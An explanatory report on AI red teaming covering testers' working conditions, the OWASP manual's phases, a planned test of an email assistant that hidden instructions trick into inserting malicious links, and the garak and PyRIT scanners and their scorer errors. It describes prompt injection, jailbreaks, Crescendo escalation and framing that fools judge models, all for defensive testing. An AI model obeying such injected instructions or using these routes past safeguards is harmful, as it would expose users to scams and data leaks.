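### A flaw in a weather system

One participant, a 22-year-old at an independent red-teaming firm, said his team had tested AI software for predicting the weather. The testers first got it to produce reports of invented weather disasters and added some jokes. Managers liked the results and thought they might work as social media promotion.

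The team then got into the underlying system and paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data. This failure was far more serious, since a forecast made without current measurements could be badly wrong and users might not know. It was also much harder to fix, because the fault lay in the system's architecture rather than in the wording of a reply.

The managers were furious and ordered the red team to stop. According to the tester, the managers wanted the blue team to win, and leaders hinted that the red team's approach was "unsustainable". The testers disabled the monitoring features that their attacks depended on. The blue team couldn't fix the underlying flaw, and the tester didn't mention anyone fixing it later.

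If the tester's account is complete, the organisation learned about a serious weakness and left it in place. The managers may have had a good reason to stop the attack, because pausing sensors that were in use could have endangered people who relied on the forecasts. Ren and colleagues don't make clear whether the sensors were in use. Even if they were, the safety concern would justify moving the test to a copy of the system, but not ignoring the flaw.

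*Organization Matters* also describes a more encouraging case. An engineer testing an app for trying on clothes and make-up found that it performed poorly when many people used it at once or had a weak connection. At first the app didn't meet the standards for release on Apple's App Store, and her team came under a lot of pressure. Her wording suggests the results later improved. Apple could refuse to distribute the app, whereas nobody outside the weather project seems to have had the power to block that project's release.

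Majumdar and colleagues recommend that organisations track every finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix hasn't caused a new problem. They accept that a company needn't fix everything, but they call red teaming without such a process "merely a performative exercise". In the weather project, the process seems to have failed before anybody attempted a repair.

### A dedicated team or engineers with other duties

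Three of the 15 participants were engineers who did red teaming alongside their main job, and another was a product manager. People in these roles know the product and can often suggest a fix. The engineer on the clothing app said her team worked out where and how to fix the problems it found.

Knowing how developers trained a model can also narrow a red teamer's search. One researcher told Ren and colleagues that people with this knowledge tend to look for bugs that the training suggests, and so run into defences the developers have already built. To get more original attacks, a manager on another project told testers to avoid those already documented online, assuming that the engineers had fixed the weaknesses they exploited. The red team could have checked whether they had.

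Part-time testers also have to find time for red teaming, which competes with everything else in a product's release schedule, as *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps testers write attacks in the voice of an invented character, notes. A dedicated team such as Microsoft's can build up experience and keep more distance from the developers, but many smaller companies can't afford one. Specialists can be short of time too. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues' 2024 study of people who work with harmful content, one red teamer said the team was "always overbooked" because the company was releasing so many features.

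None of these researchers compared how many serious failures the two arrangements uncover. A company could reasonably combine them, with engineers running routine tests and a separate team examining the riskiest products.

### Employees or contractors

Employees have steadier jobs and usually understand how the models work, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming assignment. Company norms or a confidentiality agreement may also stop them from raising concerns in public.

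Hiring contractors lets a company bring in people with more varied backgrounds for a particular project. It doesn't guarantee independence, because an outside firm still has to please its client. Both participants from independent firms described pressure to go easy on the blue team. One was the weather tester, and the other said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that they should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

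Contractors often have worse conditions than employees. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that many red teamers on short contracts get no health benefits from the company whose model they test. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that well-being sessions at the worker's company were "not for vendors", meaning staff supplied by another firm.

Most of the evidence on pay covers the wider group of people who write prompts for AI models or judge their replies, some of whom do work much like red teaming. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier, a company that supplies this labour, and for its competitors. Outlier mostly did not pay for training or meetings. In a survey of AI data workers by CWA, an American trade union, the median wage was $15 an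 hour, and 87 per cent said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained to do. The union has an interest in publicising poor conditions. Inadequate training should worry the companies too, because untrained testers are likely to miss weaknesses.

### Security specialists or other kinds of expertise

Security specialists know how to break into software, and the weather system shows why a red team needs them. But Gillespie and colleagues write that employees who red-team may know little about language, law, history or culture, and that companies don't reward them for learning. Such a team may find a way into a server but miss an insult that any member of the insulted group would recognise.

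Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied what people who know a prejudice first-hand can contribute. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area, whom employers and others often look down on. After 20 minutes of training, the participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots such as ChatGPT to express this prejudice. By their own ratings, 52 of their 82 attempts succeeded. One participant, a private tutor who had heard that parents in a certain area usually wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, asked a chatbot to play such a parent.

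An outsider might not have thought of that scenario, but Kim and colleagues didn't have outsiders attempt the same task, so their results don't show how much the participants' experience added. They do cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did, and a study in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had missed.

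Professional knowledge has limits too. *Organization Matters* describes a team that asked psychologists for advice while building a chatbot for psychological therapy. Although the psychologists knew their patients, nobody yet knew much about how those patients would behave with a chatbot. The psychologists supplied sound questionnaires, but the team had to shorten them because users were often confused or dissatisfied when a chatbot asked the questions, and some grew impatient.

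### What the work does to people

Content moderators on social media mostly review harmful material that other people have made, but red teamers also have to provoke a model into making it, often by pretending to be someone who would want it. One of the red teamers in *AURA* read white supremacist blogs to learn how their authors talk.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people in the summer of 2023 and interviewed 22. Only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did red teaming, and the rest moderated content or labelled data. The red teamers worked with harmful content for a median of 15 hours a week, while most of the sample did so for 30 to 40 hours. Some workers described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury, which is distress at having done or witnessed something that violates one's own values. Red teamers who were better at making a model misbehave could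 feel worse about themselves.

The averages were less alarming, with respondents rating their sleep between "fair" and "good" and reporting that nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. When the researchers later presented their conclusions to 14 workers, moral injury was among the problems that drew the weakest agreement. But only one of them described their role as testing AI, so the group was poorly placed to judge a problem that may affect red teamers most.

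By early 2024, some red teamers were publicly asking for more support. WBUR's *AI red teams see the internet's worst so we don't have to* (2024) features two of them, the philosopher Evan Selinger and the lawyer Brenda Leong. The red teamers in China reported that most of their companies offered no formal psychological support, and the weather tester said that he and his colleagues had to look after their own mental health.

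Pendse and colleagues argue that acting out harm can be distressing even when no real person gets hurt. They cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she answered a question wrongly. The participants knew she wasn't real but still showed signs of stress. They showed less stress, but still some, when they could communicate with her only through text. Red teamers are in a similar position, though giving somebody a shock is more direct than asking a chatbot for something hateful.

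The most direct measurements come from Kim and colleagues, whose 20 participants filled in questionnaires immediately before and after the 45-minute session. Distress rose by an average of 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, which psychologists count as a large effect. Participants also thought less well of their own group afterwards, but that result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049). Their personal self-esteem didn't change significantly.

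Five participants had reactions, including shame and a pounding heart, that were serious enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 of the 20 thought the session was too short, and many felt proud to be protecting other people from the chatbots' prejudice. The study had no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from spending 45 minutes thinking about discrimination rather than from red teaming itself. It also measured distress only once after the session, so it can't show how long the distress lasted.

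### Which protections have evidence behind them

Pendse and colleagues borrow most of their proposals from other professions. Actors "de-role" after playing a disturbing character by doing something to mark the return to their own identity. A red teamer could do this by using a separate computer profile for attacks and closing it after each session. Conflict photographers learn to recognise their own signs of stress and limit their exposure when those signs appear. Social workers benefit from a varied caseload, so managers could rotate red teamers between subjects.

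These ideas are sensible, but nobody appears to have published a trial of any of them with red teamers. The closest evidence comes from content moderators. In research that Pendse and colleagues review, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not. The most distressed people may be the most likely to seek counselling, so this doesn't prove that counselling fails. Some moderators also feared that a counsellor would report them to their employer or be traumatised by their stories. Pendse and colleagues therefore recommend paid peer supporters and counsellors who are clearly separate from the company.

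All nine red teamers in the *AURA* survey said they had access to professional support, but only five used it, so making a service available doesn't ensure that people use it.

Researchers have also studied ways to soften disturbing images, such as blurring them or removing the colour. These do little for a red teamer who has to write in a racist's voice. One red teamer preferred to work from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring not to have invented them. Practitioners who used *PersonaTeaming* also felt some distance from their prompts when they wrote as an invented character in the third person. The paper presents this as a promising direction for design, not a proven protection.

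To protect participants, Kim and colleagues warned applicants about the content, excluded seven people who showed signs of trauma, watched for distress during the session, and offered a guided meditation and a debriefing afterwards. No participant later reported sustained distress. But the participants filled in the second questionnaire before the meditation and debriefing, so the results can't show whether either helped.

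Warnings and consent are worth having even without a trial showing that they help, because people have a right to know what a job involves. Companies don't always warn workers or ask for their consent. In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, Casilli (2025) quotes a contractor who rated the output of Google's AI products and got no warning that the work would include distressing content. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) examine the same problem among people who design tasks for crowdworkers, including tasks that involve simulating harmful behaviour.

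Other protections need proper testing. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), which assessed content moderators through clinical interviews, found that ongoing stress, negative beliefs and a habit of avoiding problems predicted depression and post-traumatic stress disorder three months later. It calls for trials of changes to working conditions, such as adjusting the pace of tasks. A red team could run a small trial by giving half its members a new schedule first and comparing the two groups.

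Pendse and colleagues also suggest telling red teamers which safety features resulted from their work, since moderators felt better about the job when they knew it had helped somebody. This would be easy for a company that had acted on the red teamers' findings.

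## What written guidance tells a red team to do

Some of the red teamers in Ren, Cheon and Li's study had little say in what they tested, and the weather testers found a serious flaw and then saw managers stop the exercise. Written guidance can get a company to settle what testers may attack and who must respond before the work begins, though it can't make a manager act on bad news. A recent example is the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, published on 20 October 2026 by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that gives free advice on software security. The manual follows OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), a primer that lists techniques without fully developing them.

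### Eight phases, from planning to repair

The manual divides an exercise into eight phases and covers chatbots, agents, and systems that handle images or sound. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, describes each phase as it stood in the July draft. OWASP had opened that draft for public comment, so details may have changed by October. NeuralTrust also has an interest in promoting the manual, since the appendix features one of its own jailbreak techniques.

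In the planning phase, the team sets objectives, brings together people with the right skills and agrees on rules of engagement, which state what the testers may and may not do. Someone still has to decide how much risk the company will accept.

During reconnaissance, testers find out how the target works and what protects it. For example, they may be able to tell which family of models a chatbot uses from how it refuses unsafe requests. The team has to judge how far to trust such a guess, and whether guessing is worth the time when the product's engineers could tell them. For systems closely tied to other business processes, OWASP suggested in 2025 that testers may learn more if they start with some inside knowledge or assume that an intruder already has access.

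Attack surface mapping means identifying every point where somebody could reach or influence the system. Testers mark where data crosses from untrusted to trusted parts, then compare the map with published catalogues of threats to produce a test plan. The catalogues contain only known threats. The map may also suggest more tests than the team has time for, so the testers must choose which to run.

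In the exploitation phase, the red team carries out the attacks, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, data poisoning and model extraction. The hardest judgement is when to give up on an attack. In its 2025 guide, OWASP recommends repeating each prompt and gives 15 attempts as an example. But a prompt that works one time in a hundred has about an 86 per cent chance of failing all 15 times, so 15 failures are weak evidence that an attack doesn't work.

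Testers then look for persistence, meaning damage that outlasts the conversation, for instance because they have corrupted an agent's memory. The team has to decide how many later sessions to check. Testers also try to make the system take actions it should be restricted from taking.

In the impact assessment, the team works out what data the attack exposed and how far the harm could spread, then rates the severity on a consistent scale. If the testers used a test account, they have to estimate what would have happened with a real one.

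The reporting phase calls for results that other people can reproduce. In the remediation phase, the team gives defenders a way to detect each confirmed attack, and developers add the attack to the tests that run automatically when they change the software. The company still has to decide which failures to repair and which to accept.

The attacks are only a small part of red teaming. OWASP's 2025 guide lists 11 activities, and seven of them come after the testing, including a debriefing, a review of the exercise and a retest once developers have made fixes.

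### Planning a test of the email assistant

Suppose a company is about to let its email assistant send messages as well as summarise them. A useful objective for the red team is to find out whether a stranger's email can make the assistant send, reveal or display something the user didn't ask for. "Test for prompt injection" is a less useful objective, because the team could stop after making the assistant write one silly summary.

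The scope should list the systems the testers will attack, the kinds of test they will run and what is off limits, as OWASP advises in the 2025 guide. Here it could include the new version of the assistant, its access to the mailbox and the window that displays the summaries. Customers' real mailboxes would be off limits, so the testers would need invented accounts and mail.

The rules of engagement should cover the test environment, approved tools, data handling, emergency procedures and ways to undo changes. With written rules, the weather testers could have known in advance whether they were allowed to touch the sensors.

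The company also needs people who can recognise different kinds of failure. OWASP suggests consulting ordinary users, subject specialists, security experts and members of groups that a harm might affect. For the assistant, the company would want someone who can break into a mailbox and someone who can tell whether a suggested reply to a condolence note is hurtful.

The 2025 guide divides the tests themselves into four parts, which would apply to the assistant as follows:

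- Model evaluation would test whether the model obeys instructions hidden in an email.
- Implementation testing would try to get past the filters and standing instructions that are supposed to prevent this.
- System evaluation would examine the login, the stored mail and the assistant's permissions.
- Runtime analysis would look at how people use the assistant, for instance whether they click a suspicious link because it appears in a summary they trust.

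A script that sends thousands of prompts can help with the model, but it can't show whether people trust the summary too much.

### Agreeing on what counts as a finding

OWASP's 2025 guide mentions a red team that asked a car maker's Japanese chatbot, in English, about the legal alcohol limit for drivers. The chatbot gave the rules of English-speaking countries, which are wrong for a driver in Japan. A lawyer would probably count this as a finding, but a security engineer might not, because the question was ordinary and the reply contained nothing hateful or secret.

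If the team decides such cases afterwards, the answer may depend on who benefits. Developers with a deadline would prefer a narrow definition, and a contractor who wants to look productive would prefer a broad one. Agreeing on a definition in advance makes it harder for either to choose the one that suits them. It also lets the company compare results from month to month, because the testers keep counting the same things.

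OWASP also recommends that the team set a threshold for telling a model's ordinary errors from the effects of an attack. It reasonably gives no general figure, because an error rate that is tolerable in film recommendations would be too high in a medical product.

Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe much more specific rules for one type of harm in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*. They wrote the article for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and public bodies, so the article is partly an advertisement.

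Scale's graders score the request before they read the model's reply, so that the reply doesn't affect how malicious the request looks. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. Someone who gets an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, but someone who gets working code needs only the target.

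The two scores together determine the severity, from P0 (critical) to P2 (medium). Supplying a working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target. When a request names a victim, the model fails as soon as it describes a method. A model can also fail by refusing a legitimate request, so the testers phrase each topic in four ways and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

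Under Scale's rules, graders ignore cover stories and score what the user actually asked for. This should help to catch people like the spies who told Claude they were testing their clients' defences. But a genuine penetration tester also has a named target, and the model usually can't check the contract. The rules don't solve that problem, but they force a developer to choose between refusing some genuine testers and helping some attackers.

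In September 2026, Scale sent six models 1,849 single-turn prompts written by people, covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A language model scored the replies and counted a violation when a reply was suited to attack and specific enough to act on. An open model did worst, with violations on 44 per cent of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16 per cent, and the best two were under 1 per cent.

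These percentages leave out much of what Oathout and colleagues recommend measuring. They want testers to judge whole conversations and to attack models as agents that write and run code, but each prompt here was a single message. The percentages also count a medium violation the same as a critical one, and they don't measure excessive caution, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. The scorer may also have made mistakes.

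Definitions agreed in advance leave out failures that nobody has imagined. A list written before outsiders tested GPT-4o might well have omitted the model copying its user's voice. OWASP advises teams to send anomalies, as well as security findings, through the company's normal process for escalating problems. The car maker's team could have reported the answer about the alcohol limit this way even if it fitted none of the team's categories.

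### Reporting a malicious link

Suppose the testers find that, in 6 of 50 attempts, hidden instructions in an email make the assistant put a malicious link in its summary. According to the 2025 guide, their report should contain the test case, the evidence, an assessment of the impact and specific recommendations for a fix.

The evidence should include the exact email, the version and settings of the assistant, and all 50 summaries, including the 44 without the link. A developer who tries the email only twice has about a 77 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Without the full record, they might conclude that the testers made a mistake.

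According to NeuralTrust, the July draft of the manual includes several measures that would help here. One is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which is 12 per cent in this case. Another, pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If the true rate is 12 per cent and the attempts are independent, a scammer who sends ten such emails has about a 72 per cent chance of getting the link into at least one summary. An executive who saw only the 12 per cent figure might underestimate the danger.

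The draft also includes two measures that the company could use to judge a filter for malicious emails. Recall is the share of malicious emails that the filter catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless emails that it flags. The company needs both, because a filter that blocked every email would have perfect recall.

Rating the severity is harder. OWASP offers four levels in the 2025 guide:

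| Level | What it covers | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Immediate safety or security risks | Immediate attention |
| High | Significant ethical or operational impacts | Rapid response |
| Medium | Notable concerns | Planned repair |
| Low | Minor issues | Tracking and later consideration |

The link is probably critical if customers already have the assistant, but if the launch is a month away, someone could argue that the risk isn't immediate, even though the weakness is the same. A cruel reply to a condolence note could be high or medium, depending on who reads it. OWASP expects organisations to define their own severity levels, and attaching an example to each, as Scale does, could make the levels clearer.

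OWASP suggests judging a red team by the number and severity of the vulnerabilities it finds, but a team could raise its count by reporting trivial variations on one jailbreak. The 2025 guide does say that the real measure of success is whether the exercise properly tested the agreed scenarios.

OWASP's *AI security testing*, a separate web guide, recommends setting a minimum level of coverage in advance and reporting any types of threat the team didn't test. The report on the email assistant might list messages in other languages and instructions hidden in attached images as untested. A customer would then be less likely to mistake the report for a safety certificate.

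After the repair, the testers should rerun the original email and try new wordings, since a filter might block the first version but miss a paraphrase.

### What is law and what is advice

OWASP's publications, NIST's risk management framework and the framework's supplement on generative AI are all advice. In its 2025 guide, OWASP treats NIST's documents as the main authority on scope. NIST advises teams to consider the stage of the system's life, from design to decommissioning, as well as where a risk comes from and whether it affects the model, the infrastructure or the wider ecosystem. It also recommends diverse teams that know the field and culture in which people will use the system. NIST's advice helps a team decide what to examine, while the OWASP manual gives more detail on how to do the work.

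The guide by Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute, is closer in form to the manual. It sets out numbered steps and covers testing before and after release. In an accompanying explanation, Japan AISI says that the decision to hold an exercise belongs to either the manager responsible for developing and providing the system or the information security department. This makes someone responsible, but that person may be a manager who wants the product released. The guide's last stage includes an improvement plan and a follow-up after the improvements, much like OWASP's remediation phase.

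The European Union's AI Act requires adversarial testing, but only for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (Article 55). The act presumes that a model falls into this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic), and the European Commission can designate others. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to carry out adversarial tests and document them. They must give the documentation to regulators on request but don't have to publish it. A company doesn't take on this duty just by building an email assistant on somebody else's model.

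The United States has moved in the other direction since President Biden's order on sharing red-team results ended. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that the next administration signalled that it preferred innovation and infrastructure to an approach focused on safety and risk.

A contract can also require a company to carry out red teaming. Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over its AI products, and OWASP reports that start-ups must red team to qualify for this protection. A start-up could therefore have a strong commercial reason to test its product even where no law requires testing.

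### How well the guidance answers its critics

The 2024 paper *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, asks whether red teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater", meaning a display that reassures people without making them safer. It reviews recent exercises and the research literature, and finds that the exercises differed in what they tested, how they tested it and what decisions followed, and that their purpose was often vague. *A Critical Look at Red-Teaming Practices in Generative AI*, Gradient Flow's summary of the research, adds that there were no reporting standards and that results depended heavily on the testers' skill and budget.

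The newer guidance deals fairly well with the problem of vague purposes, because a team that follows it has to write down its objectives, scope and criteria for success. But the 2025 guide is too broad to set a team's priorities. It lists eight groups of tests for the model alone, on subjects as different as hate speech and the recovery of training data. A company could choose only the easy tests and still truthfully say it used the guide.

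Majumdar and colleagues complain instead that red teams concentrate on models and neglect the people and systems around them. OWASP has largely accepted this. Its 2025 guide cites attacks on Microsoft Copilot, presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, that mostly exploited weak search permissions rather than flaws in the model. The manual's phases on attack surfaces, persistence and impact also have testers examine much more than the model.

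Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to go further and ask questions about seven stages of a system's life. When a company retires a system, for instance, the red team should ask whether old backups still contain private data and whether its replacement might confuse users. OWASP also recommends starting early, but its process begins by gathering intelligence about a target, so it is easier to apply to a system that already exists. Proponents of the wider approach admit that it still needs suitable tools and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI.

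The guidance offers much less on disclosure. NeuralTrust lists executives, engineers and compliance staff as the readers of a report, and all of them could work for the same company. If the malicious link exploits a weakness in a model that other companies also use, those companies' customers may stay exposed. Majumdar and colleagues propose coordination centres that would pass standardised reports to everyone affected. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports about its Llama models. Under the proposal, researchers who acted in good faith would also be protected from legal action. OWASP's eight phases don't require a company to take part in any such system.

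OWASP has published criteria to help buyers choose red-teaming vendors, including warning signs of superficial services that offer only jailbreaks.

Whether red teaming is for show, as some critics charge, depends mostly on what a company does with the findings. The remediation phase in OWASP's manual is a good answer to that charge because an auditor can check whether developers have added an attack to their automated tests. But managers can still stop the work before that phase, and OWASP cannot overrule them. The manual came out only in October 2026, so there has been little time to learn whether teams that follow it get more failures fixed.

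## What scanning tools do and do not do

OWASP advises red teams to repeat each prompt many times and to turn confirmed attacks into tests that run whenever the software changes. This would be tedious by hand, so teams can use a scanner, a program that sends the prompts, collects the replies and scores them. One free scanner is garak (short for "generative AI red-teaming & assessment kit"), which NVIDIA develops with outside contributors. PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, is a free toolkit from Microsoft's AI Red Team that teams can use to build their own tests.

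*Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) addresses a developer whose security team has asked whether the company's new chatbot can be jailbroken. The developer wants a simple answer, using hardware they already own. A scanner will quickly give them a number, but interpreting it takes more work.

### A garak scan, step by step

The developer first chooses a target, which can be any model or application that takes a prompt and returns text. The attacks come from probes, each of which tries to exploit a weakness and sets what to send and how often, as garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* explains. The developer can also switch on "buffs", which alter the prompts before they reach the target, for example by translating or paraphrasing them. garak collects several replies to each prompt, because a single reply reveals little.

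Detectors then search the replies for signs of failure, each looking for one type. Each probe garak runs comes with a list of suitable detectors. Some detectors are trained classifiers, while others look for particular words. One word-based detector in garak has a list of phrases that ChatGPT used when it refused requests, and it counts any reply without such a phrase as a successful attack. It therefore reports a failure that didn't happen when a model refuses in unfamiliar words, and it can miss a real one when a model apologises and then gives the harmful answer anyway.

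At the end of the scan, garak produces a full record of the prompts and replies, a summary to read in a browser, and a separate list of the successful attacks. garak's *Reading the results* describes a small example from 2023, in which a probe designed to make GPT-2, an early language model, use offensive language collected 20 replies. One keyword detector found nothing, so the report shows a pass. Another found insults about mental disability in three replies, so the report shows "FAIL" with a failure rate of 15 per cent.

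A keyword can't show whether the model insulted somebody or quoted an insult. The sample is also so small that, even if the detector was right about all three replies, the true failure rate could plausibly be anything from 3 to 38 per cent. According to garak's *Reporting*, current versions of the tool add a confidence interval to the attack success rate, but only for samples of at least 30.

garak also grades results from 1 (worst) to 5. One grade reflects how often the target passed, and another compares it with a selection of recent models. garak's *Calibration* points out that a target can do very well in the comparison and still fail often, because the other models failed even more.

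People who want a single number can combine the grades using a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to low grades. Nine results graded 5 and one graded 1 have an ordinary average of 4.6 but a harmonic mean of 3.6. This stops good results from hiding a bad one, but a manager who sees only 3.6 can't tell whether one test went terribly or all of them were mediocre. The formula also leaves out every probe below the top two tiers of importance. Garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* calls relying on this number instead of the full report "a security risk". Garak's *FAQ* answers "No" when asked whether the results have scientific validity, because scores from different probes have no common scale.

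### Building a test with PyRIT

PyRIT leaves more of the design to its operator. To test whether a stranger's email can make the email assistant put a malicious link in its summary, a team starts with a set of prompts, in this case emails containing hidden instructions. The team can write its own or adapt material from PyRIT's library.

Converters change the form of a prompt. They can translate it, reword it in a hundred ways, turn it into a Word document or lay the text over an image. The operator can chain several converters, so a handful of emails can become thousands of test cases.

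PyRIT then sends each prompt to a target, which can be a model or, in Microsoft's example, a storage account that an AI system later reads. For the email assistant, the first target could be a test mailbox and the second could be the assistant itself.

An attack strategy determines how these parts work together. The simplest strategies send one message and score the reply. Others continue over several messages. Crescendo, for example, begins with harmless questions and gradually escalates. In these longer attacks, a second language model can write each new message based on the target's last reply.

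The scorer decides whether the attack has succeeded. Some scorers return yes or no, and others rate severity on a scale from 0 to 1, as Microsoft's *Float-Scale Scorers* explains. In a multi-turn attack, a yes ends the conversation, according to Song's *Scoring Scorers* (2026). A scoring mistake can therefore change the attack as well as the final count. If the scorer wrongly reports success on the third message, PyRIT never sends the fourth, which might have worked.

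The operator still has to choose the harm to test for, the prompts, converters, product version and number of turns, and define what counts as a successful attack. On a severity scale, this means setting a threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 could halve the number of reported failures without any change in the product. A person can also edit the attack prompts and decide the final scores, according to Talk Python's podcast notes, *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*.

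### Why most alarms can be false

Somebody has to read the report because the scorer makes mistakes. Suppose a scan produces 1,000 replies, of which 20 are real failures, and the scorer catches 90 per cent of the failures but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good replies. It would flag 67 replies, of which only 18 are real failures.

| | Real failures | Good replies |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer raises an alarm | 18 | 49 |
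| Scorer raises no alarm | 2 | 931 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms (27 per cent) are real failures. The failure rate in the report is 6.7 per cent, more than three times the true rate of 2 per cent. The scorer is still useful, because reading 67 replies is much less work than reading 1,000. But it missed the other two failures, which are among the 933 replies it did not flag for reading.

The scorer does badly here because real failures are rare. If half the replies were failures, the same scorer would raise 450 true alarms and 25 false ones, so 95 per cent of its alarms would be right. A scorer can therefore look excellent on a test set with many failures but produce mostly false alarms on a well-defended product.

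If the team knows how often the scorer makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the measured rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the invented figures, this is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), which gives the correct 2 per cent. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the team assumed the scorer wrongly flagged 4 per cent of good replies instead of 5, it would estimate a true rate of 3.1 per cent. If it assumed 6 per cent, it would estimate 0.8 per cent.

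garak's confidence intervals allow for a detector's mistakes if somebody has measured them. Otherwise, the calculation treats the detector as perfect. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* acknowledges that some detectors have never been through such an evaluation, so a narrow interval in a report may only mean that the sample was large.

### How often scorers are wrong

During real operations, Microsoft's red team noticed that its scorers sometimes counted off-topic replies as harmful and could miss harmful replies that included disclaimers and polite wording. Song describes how the team and outside experts then spent months collecting and grading several hundred replies by hand to measure these errors.

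Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* includes results for a scorer that asks GPT-4o whether a reply is a refusal and counts everything else as a successful attack. It caught 94 per cent of the real successes, and 79 per cent of its alarms were right. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged 46 of the 189 replies that were not successful attacks, or 24 per cent. At the same error rates, it would raise about 19 true alarms and 239 false ones in the invented scan, so 7 per cent of its alarms would be right. The real figure could be higher or lower, because hand-picked test replies may be harder or easier to judge than those from an ordinary scan.

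This scorer has an F1 score of 0.86, which would still rank as "excellent" by garak's standards because it is above 0.8. F1 combines the share of real failures that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The second share depends on how common failures are in the test set.

Another PyRIT scorer asks GPT-4o directly whether the attacker achieved their objective. Its alarms were correct more often, 89 per cent of the time, but it found only 70 per cent of the successful attacks. A team that will check every alarm by hand may prefer the first scorer, because it misses fewer successful attacks and the team can discard its false alarms.

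Accuracy also varies with the subject. When GPT-4o rated the severity of violent content from 0 to 1, its scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.16. For exploits, meaning help with attacking computers, the average difference was 0.34, more than a full step on the underlying five-point scale. These figures support an earlier finding by Bullwinkel and colleagues that language models are less reliable scorers in cybersecurity.

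Automated scorers other than Microsoft's also make errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated scorers with the majority verdicts of human raters on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task caught 97 per cent of the harmful replies, and 84 per cent of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models used as judges caught between 6 and 65 per cent of the harmful replies. A developer who used the worst of them could have concluded that a highly vulnerable model was nearly secure.

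In the same study, adding harmless framing around a harmful reply, without changing the harmful text, reversed the verdicts of chat models acting as judges in 57 to 100 per cent of cases. A single sentence of refusal at the start was often enough. Models can produce such replies without any attempt to deceive the scorer, since many routinely add disclaimers.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, tested scorers, which judge whether a reply is a jailbreak, on 100 labelled replies. A rule-based scorer from earlier jailbreak research wrongly flagged 23 per cent of the harmless replies, and a classifier based on BERT, an older language model, missed 74 per cent of the jailbreaks.

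The most direct evidence on scanners comes from Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 replies. They scored these replies once with garak's default detectors, most of which follow fixed rules, and once with the language model Grok 4.1. The two methods disagreed on more than 5 per cent of the replies in 22 categories, and on more than half in six of those. Since the replies were identical, the disagreement came entirely from the scoring.

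Erez and colleagues then used a third model, GPT-5.2, to judge which scorer was right. Measured against its judgments, changing the scorers raised accuracy from 72 to 89 per cent. They compared some of these judgments with human labels, but most of the reference still comes from one model, and two language models may make the same mistakes. The disagreement between scorers is therefore better established than the improvement in accuracy. The study used garak version 0.13.2, and some detectors may have changed since then, as garak had reached a pre-release of version 0.17.2 by October 2026.

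Scoring methods sometimes disagree because they define a successful attack differently. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), one method counts a nonsensical reply that contains no refusal as a failed attack and the other counts it as a success, though both may be working as designed.

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) concludes that a reported success rate can depend more on the scorer than on the attack. It proposes replacing one open-ended judgement with several simpler tasks, which reduces false alarms but misses some real jailbreaks. The experiments used only small models, so the method may not work as well on larger ones. Any team can already take an easier precaution by labelling a few hundred of its own replies by hand and publishing the scorer's error rates next to its results.

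### A hundred tries

Scanners can easily repeat an attack, which makes them more likely to catch rare failures. If an attack worked on 1 per cent of tries, for example, it would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries.

Real tries are often not independent. The 1 per cent might be an average over 100 prompts, one of which always works while the other 99 never do. Repeating a randomly chosen prompt 100 times would then succeed only 1 per cent of the time, but trying each prompt once would always succeed. Setting the temperature to zero, as Erez and colleagues did, makes repetition less useful because the model gives nearly the same reply each time. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than 63 per cent, and developers can train a model to attack in this way.

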